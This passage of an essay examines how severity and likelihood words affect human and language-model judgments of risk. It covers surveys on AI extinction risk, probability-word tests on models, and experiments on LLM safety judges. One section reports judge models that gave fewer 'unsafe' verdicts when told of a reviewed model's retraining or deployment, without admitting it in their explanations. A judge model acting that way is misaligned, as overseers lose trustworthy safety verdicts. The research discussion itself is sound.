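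In another experiment, 601 people read about a politician whose legislation "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. They rated how much the families would like it at 3.0 for "caused" and 5.3 for "produced", on a 7-point scale. The difference may not come from tone alone, because "work" is ambiguous. The University of Michigan's *Word choice* describes the "caused" work as seeming burdensome and the "produced" work as advantageous. Readers may have imagined different facts, such as extra paperwork in one case and extra jobs in the other.

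The effects were smaller when the sentence was clearer. A bank's slogan scored 3.21 out of 5 with "lend" and 2.99 with "loan". Hauser and Schwarz caution that the experiments cover only a few words, although a rough search of 13,772 English words found 307 more candidates.

Some experiments test whether the words that usually appear near a word affect how people judge statements containing it. This method wouldn't work for "catastrophic", because the word is openly negative and an experimenter couldn't separate the influence of its usual neighbours from that of the word itself. The method suits the plainer words in a risk statement, such as "cause" or "contribute".

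People can also be more reluctant to apply a stronger word. Hauser and Schwarz cite a study by Berkland and colleagues (2022) in which participants were less likely to find someone guilty of "rape" than of "nonconsensual sexual intercourse". Hauser and Schwarz attribute this to the words' associations with guilt, but people may also want better evidence before they apply a graver word. By analogy, a reader might accept that a model could do "severe" harm but reject the same claim with "catastrophic" in place of "severe".

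### When the word is evidence

Two groups given the same facts can reasonably judge them differently when the label changes, because each group also knows which word the writer chose. If a surveyor calls a crack in a wall "serious" rather than "noticeable", the owner has more reason to worry, since the surveyor has probably seen hundreds of cracks and knows which ones matter. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. Even when two descriptions are equally true of the same facts, the choice between them can be evidence of something the writer knows or believes.

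The strength of this evidence can be calculated. Suppose that 30% of the risks in a field are grave, and that writers call 60% of the grave risks "catastrophic" and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 risks, 300 are grave, and writers call 180 of them catastrophic. They also use the word for 140 of the other 700. A reader who sees "catastrophic" and knows nothing else about the risk should conclude that the probability of a grave risk is 180 out of 320:

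0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

A reader who sees the word "catastrophic" and raises the probability that a risk is grave from 30% to 56% has made no error. The probability falls to about 18% when writers leave the word out, because 120 of the 680 risks they don't call catastrophic are grave.

How far the probability rises depends on how much more often writers use the word for grave risks than for others. In the table, the starting probability is always 30%, and only how often the writer uses the word for each kind of risk varies.

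| Writer | Uses "catastrophic" for grave risks | Uses it for other risks | Probability that the risk is grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Careful writer | 60% | 2% | 93% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Follows a rule to use it always | 100% | 100% | 30% |

A reporter at *The Guardian* who writes "climate crisis" may be following the style guide. In that case, the term reflects the editors' view of the climate and reveals very little about the reporter's view of the flood or heatwave in the article. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) argues that precision is a reason to choose words carefully in journalism, policy and law, whether or not "crisis" moves anyone. Readers also learn more from the word "catastrophic" when a writer reserves it for the worst cases.

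The calculation may also help explain why the climate terms had so little effect. A reader who is already 95% sure a risk is grave should become only about 98% sure when the writer in the original example calls it catastrophic. If everyone uses the word, it shouldn't change her confidence at all. Where people know almost nothing, as with endocrination, even a weak clue can reasonably change their answer a lot.

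Readers don't have percentages like these, so they have to guess a writer's habits from experience, and they can guess wrong. They may also respond without thinking about the writer. Hauser and Schwarz describe experiments in which people briefly saw a word like "cause" and then had to sort other words and pictures as good or bad. They sorted bad ones faster after words that usually appear in negative contexts, which suggests that the association is at least partly automatic.

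Automatically expecting something bad after the word "cause" is reasonable if most things that people describe as "caused" really are bad. But this expectation misleads readers who learned the word in a different setting from the writer. Hauser and Schwarz suggest that scientists may use "cause" in more neutral contexts than the public does. A scientist who writes that a pill "causes" some change may mean nothing bad by it, but a patient could take it as a warning.

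### When this defence fails

The calculation assumes that the writer chose the word, but a stipulated definition leaves her little choice. Suppose a policy defines any event with at least 1,000 deaths as "catastrophic", and a reader knows that an event would kill 5,000. The writer has to call it catastrophic whether she is worried or calm, so the word is no evidence about her opinion, and a reader who started at 30% should stay there. If he would have been less alarmed by "Category A" with the same definition, he is making a mistake.

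If "catastrophic" is defined as at least 1,000 deaths, a reader who doesn't know the death toll can learn that minimum from the word, but he could learn the same from "Category A" if it had the same definition. New York's legislators chose to replace the term "critical harm", which may reflect how they saw the problem or what they wanted the public to feel. A company's use of "catastrophic risk" in a report to California is much weaker evidence of its views, because the term comes from the law.

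A reader who already has all of the writer's evidence can't use this defence either. Suppose he has read the same test results and concluded that there is a 30% chance that the risk is grave. If he moves to 56% after seeing that the writer calls the risk "catastrophic", he is counting the test results twice, once directly and again through her summary.

A patient who sees the same X-ray as the radiologist can still learn something when the radiologist calls the fracture "serious", because the patient doesn't know how to read X-rays. The defence fails completely only if the reader has the same evidence as the writer and can judge it equally well.

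Giving participants identical facts isn't enough to show that a shift in their judgment is a mistake, because they may reasonably think the writer knows more than they do. In the depression study, people imagined that a trained doctor had just listened to their symptoms, so they had good reason to take the diagnosis seriously. To rule this out, a researcher could tell participants that a computer had picked the word at random after someone else wrote the facts. If people who believed this still judged a "catastrophic" risk to be worse than a "severe" one with the same death toll and probability, the writer's knowledge couldn't justify the difference.

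## Experiments on the wording of AI risk

Most experiments on warnings about AI vary both the danger and the words used to describe it. They show which dangers worry people, but not whether "catastrophic" alarms readers more than "severe" when both words describe the same evidence. The closest thing to a test of wording comes from surveys in which AI researchers answered slightly different questions about human extinction.

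### Headlines about extinction and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

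Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, or how likely the outcomes are and how large their impact would be. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 3,000 from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

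The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
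| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less concerned about present harms. The best evidence that they distract from those harms is a 0.42-point drop in concern in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The larger third experiment found a slight rise. Working back from its unadjusted p-value gives a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change,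 so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

That is fairly good evidence that the headlines don't distract individual readers, at least just after reading them. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that talk of extinction could still affect which harms institutions fund, study and regulate.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of words. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines for all the groups in the style of *The New York Times*, so that any differences would come from the content. An experiment on wording would keep the content the same and vary the words. The headlines about extinction probably sounded more alarming even in the same style, so subject and tone changed together.

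One of the questions also shows how hard it is to measure severity. Participants rated "how significant" the impact of each outcome would be, and they gave existential risks about the same ratings as present harms, although human extinction would be far worse than biased decisions. "Significant" is a degree word, and someone can reasonably think that both outcomes are extremely significant and give both a 9. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people are "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings suggest that this is because they think those risks are more likely, not because they think the harm would be greater.

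### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. For each risk, one version followed a single victim and the other gave statistics on the size of the problem. Ward and her colleagues drafted the stories with ChatGPT and tried to keep their length and tone the same.

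All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more (p = 0.016), a tiny difference on any ordinary rating scale. Participants also found these stories more vivid, although one figure caption reverses this. When the analysis controlled for vividness, the remaining difference was 0.02 points and could easily have been chance. Ward and her colleagues conclude that vividness explains the effect. They may be right, but they didn't assign vividness at random, and people who find a story worrying may call it vivid for that reason.

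This experiment changed the facts as well as the wording, since one version described a person and the other gave statistics. Still, the statistics described more harm and produced less concern. If concern doesn't simply rise with the amount of harm, replacing "severe" with "catastrophic" might not raise it much, because "catastrophic" implies more harm but is just as abstract.

Writers may be able to tell compelling stories about extinction even though it has no victims yet. The most compelling story in the experiment was about an imaginary future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, while the other stories came from news reports.

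### Messages meant to mobilize people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction do less to mobilize the public than warnings about everyday harms. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition.

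Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it is worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only how messages compare with each other, so one theme would come last whether all 18 messages persuaded people to act or none did. Hoes and Gilardi used a control group to compare reading about extinction with reading nothing, and in their experiments the headlines did change people's views. The two results are compatible because a message about extinction can have some effect and still be less persuasive than a message about jobs.

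Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so its rank can depend on one badly written sentence. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Removing it raises the average score for mental health to zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. The messages about existential risk may have had the same problem.

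Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the messages' tactics, such as appealing to consensus or telling a story, and concluded that theme matters more than tactic. This is some evidence that subject matters more than presentation, but it isn't evidence about the effect of severity words, because a message about losing a job and one about human extinction make different claims however they are worded.

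Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for extinction partly by people's reluctance to think about death. But weapons of mass destruction are also reminders of death, and messages about them scored higher. Their other explanations include people's inability to relate extinction to their own experience and their tendency to underestimate exponential growth. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological effects they rely on apply to AI.

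The paper is advocacy as well as research. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they write that they want to mobilize parts of the public "to demand action" on AI. They have no obvious reason to play down extinction, since they worry about it themselves and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. However, Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, and the message test was meant to validate a strategy based on them. The results would be more convincing if researchers with no campaign to plan repeated the test with more messages.

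### Questions about extinction

The research organization AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023. The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". To find out how much the wording matters, the researchers used three versions of the question and showed each respondent only one.

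| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

AI advances could cause extinction without a loss of control, for example if people used AI that works as intended to make a weapon. The question about loss of control therefore describes a narrower event, which can't be more probable than the broader one, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities. If the researchers assigned the versions at random, a gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had a similar gap, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%, although far fewer people answered.

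One explanation for the gap is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have found the same pattern with other events. Judging a detailed story more probable than a part of it is called the conjunction fallacy. Another explanation is that some respondents took the question to mean "If humans can't control AI, how probable is it that this causes extinction?" A higher answer to that question would be sensible, and the gap would then come from what the words describe rather than their tone.

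The gap is about 0.13 standard deviations, which is small compared with the disagreement among respondents, but it can mislead people who compare surveys. The median was 10% for loss of control in 2022 and 5% for AI advances in general in 2023. A journalist who compared these two figures would report that researchers had become half as worried, although the median for each wording was the same in both years.

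The answer format mattered more than the named cause. In another question, respondents assumed that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and divided 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst category an average of 9%. This category is broader than extinction or severe disempowerment, so its probability should have been at least as high as the 16.2% for AI advances in general. People may give lower numbers when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes.

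A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme example, found an even larger effect. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds of other improbable events. Both results suggest that the way researchers collect an answer can matter more than a change of label, though neither involves a severity word.

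AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the question about AI advances in general, which had produced a median of 5% a year earlier. The mean across all three wordings was 18.2%, from 1,489 answers. The wording could still have affected answers despite the similar means. In 2023 the combined mean would have been 16.6%, close to the 16.2% for the general question, even though the other two versions were five points apart.

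Portfolio also warns readers not to treat these figures as the probability of extinction, because the question includes severe and permanent disempowerment. A respondent might think extinction very unlikely but give 20% because he thinks machines might end up in charge. Each respondent decides what counts as "severe", so two people with the same forecast could give different answers.

The gap is even wider in the fourth survey's question about timing. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098, 56 years later, for the automation of every occupation, even though occupations consist of tasks. According to Portfolio, the survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large but thinks differences in definition and framing contribute to it.

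### A test of four labels

None of these studies tests "catastrophic", "severe", "serious" and "significant" with the same evidence about an AI model. A simple experiment could do this. Every participant would read a passage with the same test results from a system card, such as that a model broke into 30 of 100 simulated company networks without human help. The passage would end with "If criminals obtained this model, it could cause ___ harm", with one of the four words in the blank.

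Half of the participants would also read a definition, such as "This means the deaths of at least 1,000 people," which would be the same for all four words. The researchers would randomly assign participants to eight groups, one for each word with the definition and one for each word without it.

People must be able to accept the definition for any of the words. The Delphi study's minimum for "catastrophic", more than a million deaths, would sound absurd as a definition of "significant", and participants might ignore it. A minimum of 1,000 deaths is high for "significant" and low for "catastrophic" by some AI researchers' standards, but it is probably believable for both.

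The experiment needs separate questions about four things:

- Likelihood, as a percentage chance that the harm happens within ten years.
- Severity, as the number of people who would die if it did.
- Trust in the honesty and competence of whoever wrote the passage.
- Support for delaying the model's release, on a scale from 1 to 7.

A single question about "concern" doesn't separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. In the 2023 survey, 86% of AI researchers thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but Grace and colleagues couldn't tell whether the respondents considered it especially disastrous or especially likely. The question about AI's capability in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment may also have mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions for the second.

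The questions would refer to "the harm described above", so that their wording is the same for every group. Some participants would write that eight billion people would die, and a few such answers would greatly raise the average, so the researchers should compare medians or logarithms of the severity estimates. A fifth question, about how worried the passage made people feel, would help separate feelings from views about policy.

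Experiments should also use several passages, with each participant reading only one. The mental health message shows how much a result can depend on a single text.

### Why the groups have to be large

Changing a label may well have a small effect. The word "depression" had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations on perceived seriousness, two of the extinction questions differed by 0.13, and most of the climate terms had no detectable effect. An experiment on severity words should therefore be able to detect an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations.

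An effect of that size can still matter. If 50% of readers want to delay a release after reading "severe", a rise of 0.1 standard deviations would bring that share to about 55%, enough to decide a close vote.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With 1,570 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of √(2/1,570), or about 0.036 standard deviations. To pass the usual 5% test, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.07. If the true difference is 0.1, the observed one will be above 0.07 about 80% of the time, because 0.07 is 0.84 standard errors below 0.1. As a formula, with *n* for the number of people in each group:

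*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

Since the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

| Aim, with 80% power | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.4 between two labels | 99 |
| Detect a difference of 0.2 between two labels | 393 |
| Detect a difference of 0.1 between two labels | 1,570 |
| The same, with a stricter test because four labels make six pairs | About 2,420 |
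| Detect that a definition removes a difference of 0.1 | 3,140 |

Eight groups of 1,570 come to 12,560 people, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments. The last row requires twice as many people per group because it compares two uncertain differences. Researchers with a limited budget could drop "serious" and "significant". That would leave two labels and four groups, so 12,560 people would be enough for 3,140 in each.

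The 2023 survey included a smaller test. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition with an extra example, about bias in AI models. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, which was far from statistically significant. With 1,329 respondents in total, the result is consistent with a true effect anywhere from about −0.14 to +0.08, so it rules out a large effect of the added example but not one of −0.1.

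### Which result would favour which explanation

The table gives the pattern of answers that would favour each of five explanations.

| Explanation | What "catastrophic" would do, compared with "severe" |
|---|---|
| Descriptive meaning | Raise the estimated deaths and support for delay, but only without a definition |
| Expressive meaning or connotation | Raise worry and support for delay even with a definition and equal estimates of deaths |
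| Word choice as evidence | The same, but mostly among people who trust the writer |
| Severity effect | Raise the estimated likelihood along with the estimated deaths |
| Suspicion of exaggeration | Lower trust, and leave support for delay unchanged or lower |

The word "catastrophic" might make readers imagine more deaths but also trust the writer less, and the two effects could cancel out in their support for a delay. An experiment that measured only that support would then find no difference between "catastrophic" and "significant", which would wrongly suggest that readers had treated the words as interchangeable.

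It would be hardest to tell whether a word affects judgments through its expressive meaning or because readers treat the choice of word as evidence. Measuring participants' trust in the writer would help little, because people who are already afraid of AI may trust anyone who warns about it. If the label still affected judgments when participants were given a definition, researchers would need a second experiment in which they tell half of the participants that a computer picked the word at random.

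If no label moved any of the answers by 0.1 standard deviations or more, companies could stop worrying about which of these four words to use, at least for readers like the participants. But the participants would most likely be members of the public, as in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and few members of the public read system cards. Officials and safety researchers do read them, and they may know that "severe" has a particular meaning at OpenAI and "catastrophic" has another in California. Nobody could recruit 12,560 of these readers. A study of a few hundred officials could detect an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations between two labels, but couldn't show whether there were smaller effects.

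## How language models read and use risk words

Language models read system cards too, as officials and safety researchers do. Someone without time for a 186-page risk report can ask a model to summarize it, and Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of that report. Models also grade other models. In many safety tests, a "judge" model receives a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that people base model rankings and deployment decisions on such verdicts.

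### From a word to a number

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to translate eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into whole-number probabilities from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a short reason. The researchers compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of human readers.

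The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and gave nearly the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. People disagree about "possible" more than about most of the other words. Some take it to mean a chance of nearly zero, and others about half.

Models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely", "improbable", "likely" and "probable". Adding the numbers for opposite words shows the size of this upward bias. Without it, the two would total 100%, as they would if "likely" meant 80% and "unlikely" meant 20%.

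| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average rise per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 points |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

The study's abstract mentions the bias only for negative words, but the evidence that the bias is larger for these words is weak. The extra rise averaged 2.1 points when models gave only a number (p = 0.05), and it wasn't statistically significant when they also gave a reason. Petridis and colleagues call the difference "suggestive rather than established".

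The bias also depends on which people the models are compared with. In the pooled health studies, the public's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" were 18% and 72%, which add up to 90. Compared with those figures, the models' average rise for this pair is only about three points, which is small relative to the disagreement among people.

Asking for a reason made each model's answers more stable but increased the differences between models. It also led to errors by two models. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

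### There and back

In a third test, each model received a number and chose a word for it, then turned that word back into a number in a separate query. The researchers used 30 random whole numbers and repeated each one five times.

A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average, so a useful model has to do better. A model that uses only a few numbers has to round, which makes some error unavoidable. With *k* evenly spaced values, each covers a band 100/*k* points wide, and the average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, or 25/*k* points. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its error could hardly have been below 1.7 points.

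Its actual error was 4.5 points, the lowest of the 19. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by 6.6 points and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Four small models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the performance of one of them, Mistral 7B, from chance.

A low error shows that a model writes and reads probability words consistently, but not that it uses them as people do. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 60% and read it back as 60% would get a perfect score.

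### From numbers to words

A language model that drafts a risk assessment has to choose words to describe probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, most of them small, do this. Each prompt contained 100 simulated estimates of one probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to pick one of seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven terms for how certain the prediction was. The scenarios included floods, cancer, gambling and restaurant recommendations.

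The researchers scored each model's word choices from 0 to 1, rewarding stronger words for higher values and deducting points for words the model never used. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always gave the same answer to the same prompt, while the other eight models scored between 0.18 and 0.78. Four models used all seven likelihood words: GPT-5.4, two versions of Qwen3, and Olmo3 7B. Using every word didn't guarantee a high score, since Olmo3 scored only 0.39.

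When describing uncertainty, no model used all seven words, and none scored above 0.40. The models used descriptors from the middle of the scale, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", however widely the estimates were spread. Giving them the exact centre of the distribution and a measure of its concentration didn't help, so the problem seems to be word choice rather than arithmetic.

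I think the uncertainty scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are. For a probability near 50%, the widest distributions in the test ran from about 36% to 64% and the narrowest from about 47% to 53%. Calling either "completely uncertain" would be odd, yet a model lost points if it never used the phrase. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the words against the spread of the distributions instead of their concentration, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. They also accept that some of the caution may be appropriate.

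Still, a model should distinguish the wide distributions from the narrow ones, and most did so poorly. That could matter for risk reports, since a summary that changed Anthropic's "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons to "somewhat uncertain" would understate the uncertainty.

The two studies differ on whether a model's wording would lead people to underestimate or overestimate a risk. Petridis and colleagues reason that a model that interprets "unlikely" as 25% will use the word for a 25% risk, so a person who interprets it as 18% will underestimate the danger. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared nine models' word choices with ranges that experts had set for each word, and found that all nine tended to overstate the likelihood. The studies used different human standards and mostly different models. Both tested GPT-5.4, whose word choices overstated the likelihood by only about one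 percentage point on average.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose a developer estimates three probabilities. One model puts them into words for a summary, and another model reads the summary and fills in a table of risks. All the numbers here are invented.

| Developer's estimate | First model writes | Second model reads | Error in points | Second number divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Very unlikely | 5% | 4.8 | 25 |
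| 4% | Very unlikely | 5% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 70% | Likely | 75% | 5 | 1.07 |

The errors in the first and last rows are almost equal in percentage points, and both are close to GPT-5.5's average in the real test. But the error in the first row makes the estimated risk 25 times as large, while the error in the last row hardly matters. If the harm in the first row were 1,000 deaths, the estimate of expected deaths would rise from 2 to 50. The first two risks also have the same estimated probability, although one was actually 20 times as probable as the other.

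Neither study tested probabilities this small. Petridis and colleagues used whole percentages, and the lowest central value in the other study was 5%. Good results on those scales are therefore weak evidence of how models handle the probabilities that matter most for AI catastrophes.

### Does the outcome change the likelihood word?

It isn't clear whether models show the severity effect, as people do when they know the base rates are equal. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found no consistent effect of the stakes across their stories, which included one about "catastrophic floods" and one about restaurants. But they compared how well the models scored on each story, which doesn't show whether the models chose a stronger word for a 15% chance of a flood than for a 15% chance of a good dinner.

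Petridis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. In a 2024 study they describe, models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanied a statement they treated as true, and this effect was much larger than in people. By analogy, two models could interpret "it is possible that the system will escape control" differently if their training gave them different assumptions about AI.

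### Rewording a judge's instructions

Experiments that use language models as judges come closer to isolating the effect of wording, because researchers can keep the evidence identical and change only the text around it. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently, researchers also have to measure how often its verdict changes when the prompt does not.

Weng and colleagues showed judges the same records of agents' behaviour under differently worded safety policies. Some rewrites replaced a phrase with a synonym, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", and others moved the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that these rewrites kept the policy's meaning. Another comparison deliberately changed the policy from strict to lenient, for example by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations".

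In the table, the columns for synonyms and moved exceptions show changed verdicts beyond those that occur with identical prompts.

| Judge | Identical prompt | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | −0.6 | +2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +1.1 | +6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +0.6 | +9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +5.8 | +6.6 | 35.0% |
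| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Synonyms had little effect on any judge except Gemini 3 Flash. Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, while the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite was 10.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash when the rewrite only restructured the policy's sentences. All but one of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

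The paper also counts 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's changed verdicts as unreasonable, because the cases were clear and the policies were equivalent. But the model changed its verdicts no more often when the wording differed than when the prompts were identical, so those changes may be noise rather than a response to wording.

The lenient policy is the closest these experiments come to testing a degree word. The results suggest that judges treat "significant" as a higher bar than "any". But the policy also changed other phrases, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from "significant".

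### Stronger words in the evidence

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked six models to sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles and attacks on civilians, then inserted or replaced single words in the reports. Adding "brutally" to reports from Cameroon changed the category in 26.2% of 42 cases, compared with 12.2% for neutral edits, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (p = 0.045).

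This is weak evidence that a more intense word matters. The researchers list 16 words and phrases for Cameroon, so chance could easily produce one result like this. "Violently" had no reliable effect. The models were also small, and one that the researchers trained specifically on African conflict reports never changed its answer in the Cameroon tests.

The word "unprovoked" had a clearer effect in Nigeria, where it changed 21.1% of 114 answers, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. But an unprovoked attack differs from a battle, so a careful human reader might also change the category.

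Other experiments add a fact or a label. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judge models what would happen to the model they were reviewing, for example that low scores would lead to its retraining. One judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on borderline answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high-scoring models would go to millions of users. The paper reports an average fall of about three percentage points, but the detailed results for its two safety benchmarks average about 1.6.

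A keyword search found no mention of these consequences from the judge that wrote out its reasoning. Similarly, in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), swapping the source labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%, but judges' explanations almost never referred to the labels. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether a word influenced its verdict.

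Newer judges still have such biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests, including ones that changed the order or emotional tone of answers. On average across the tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o.

### "Catastrophic" and "severe" remain untested

None of these experiments replaces "catastrophic" with "severe" in a description of the same evidence, so any effect of severity words on models is conjecture. Models learn from human writing, in which "catastrophic" usually describes worse events than "severe" does, so they may well rate a "catastrophic" risk higher. They might also assume the same ranking when reading documents that define the words differently, and tell a user that California's "catastrophic risk" is worse than OpenAI's "severe harm".

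Language models that act as judges already use severity words. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a model rates medical advice from 0 to 5, where 5 is "catastrophic", defined as life-threatening if someone acts on the advice without supervision. A researcher could rename level 5 "severe", keep the definition and run the same judge again. If the judge then gave more answers a 5, the word "catastrophic" must have made it less likely to give that rating, despite the definition.

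The proposed experiment with four labels would also be much easier with models than with officials, because a model can answer thousands of times without remembering the other versions. A thousand answers from one model would show precisely how that model responds to a word, but not how a thousand different readers would, and another model might respond differently.

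## Definitions, numbers and fixed scales as remedies

If people read risk words differently, the obvious remedy is to give each word a fixed meaning. Several organisations have done this for likelihood words, and researchers have measured how well it works. There is much less evidence on whether it works for severity words and risk ratings.

### Tables for likelihood words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, prints a table in its reports that defines likelihood terms as probabilities. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

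Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. One group never saw the panel's table defining its probability words, and another could open it by clicking a button. The rest read sentences with a numerical range next to the probability word. Adding these ranges reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The table alone helped less. A quarter of participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

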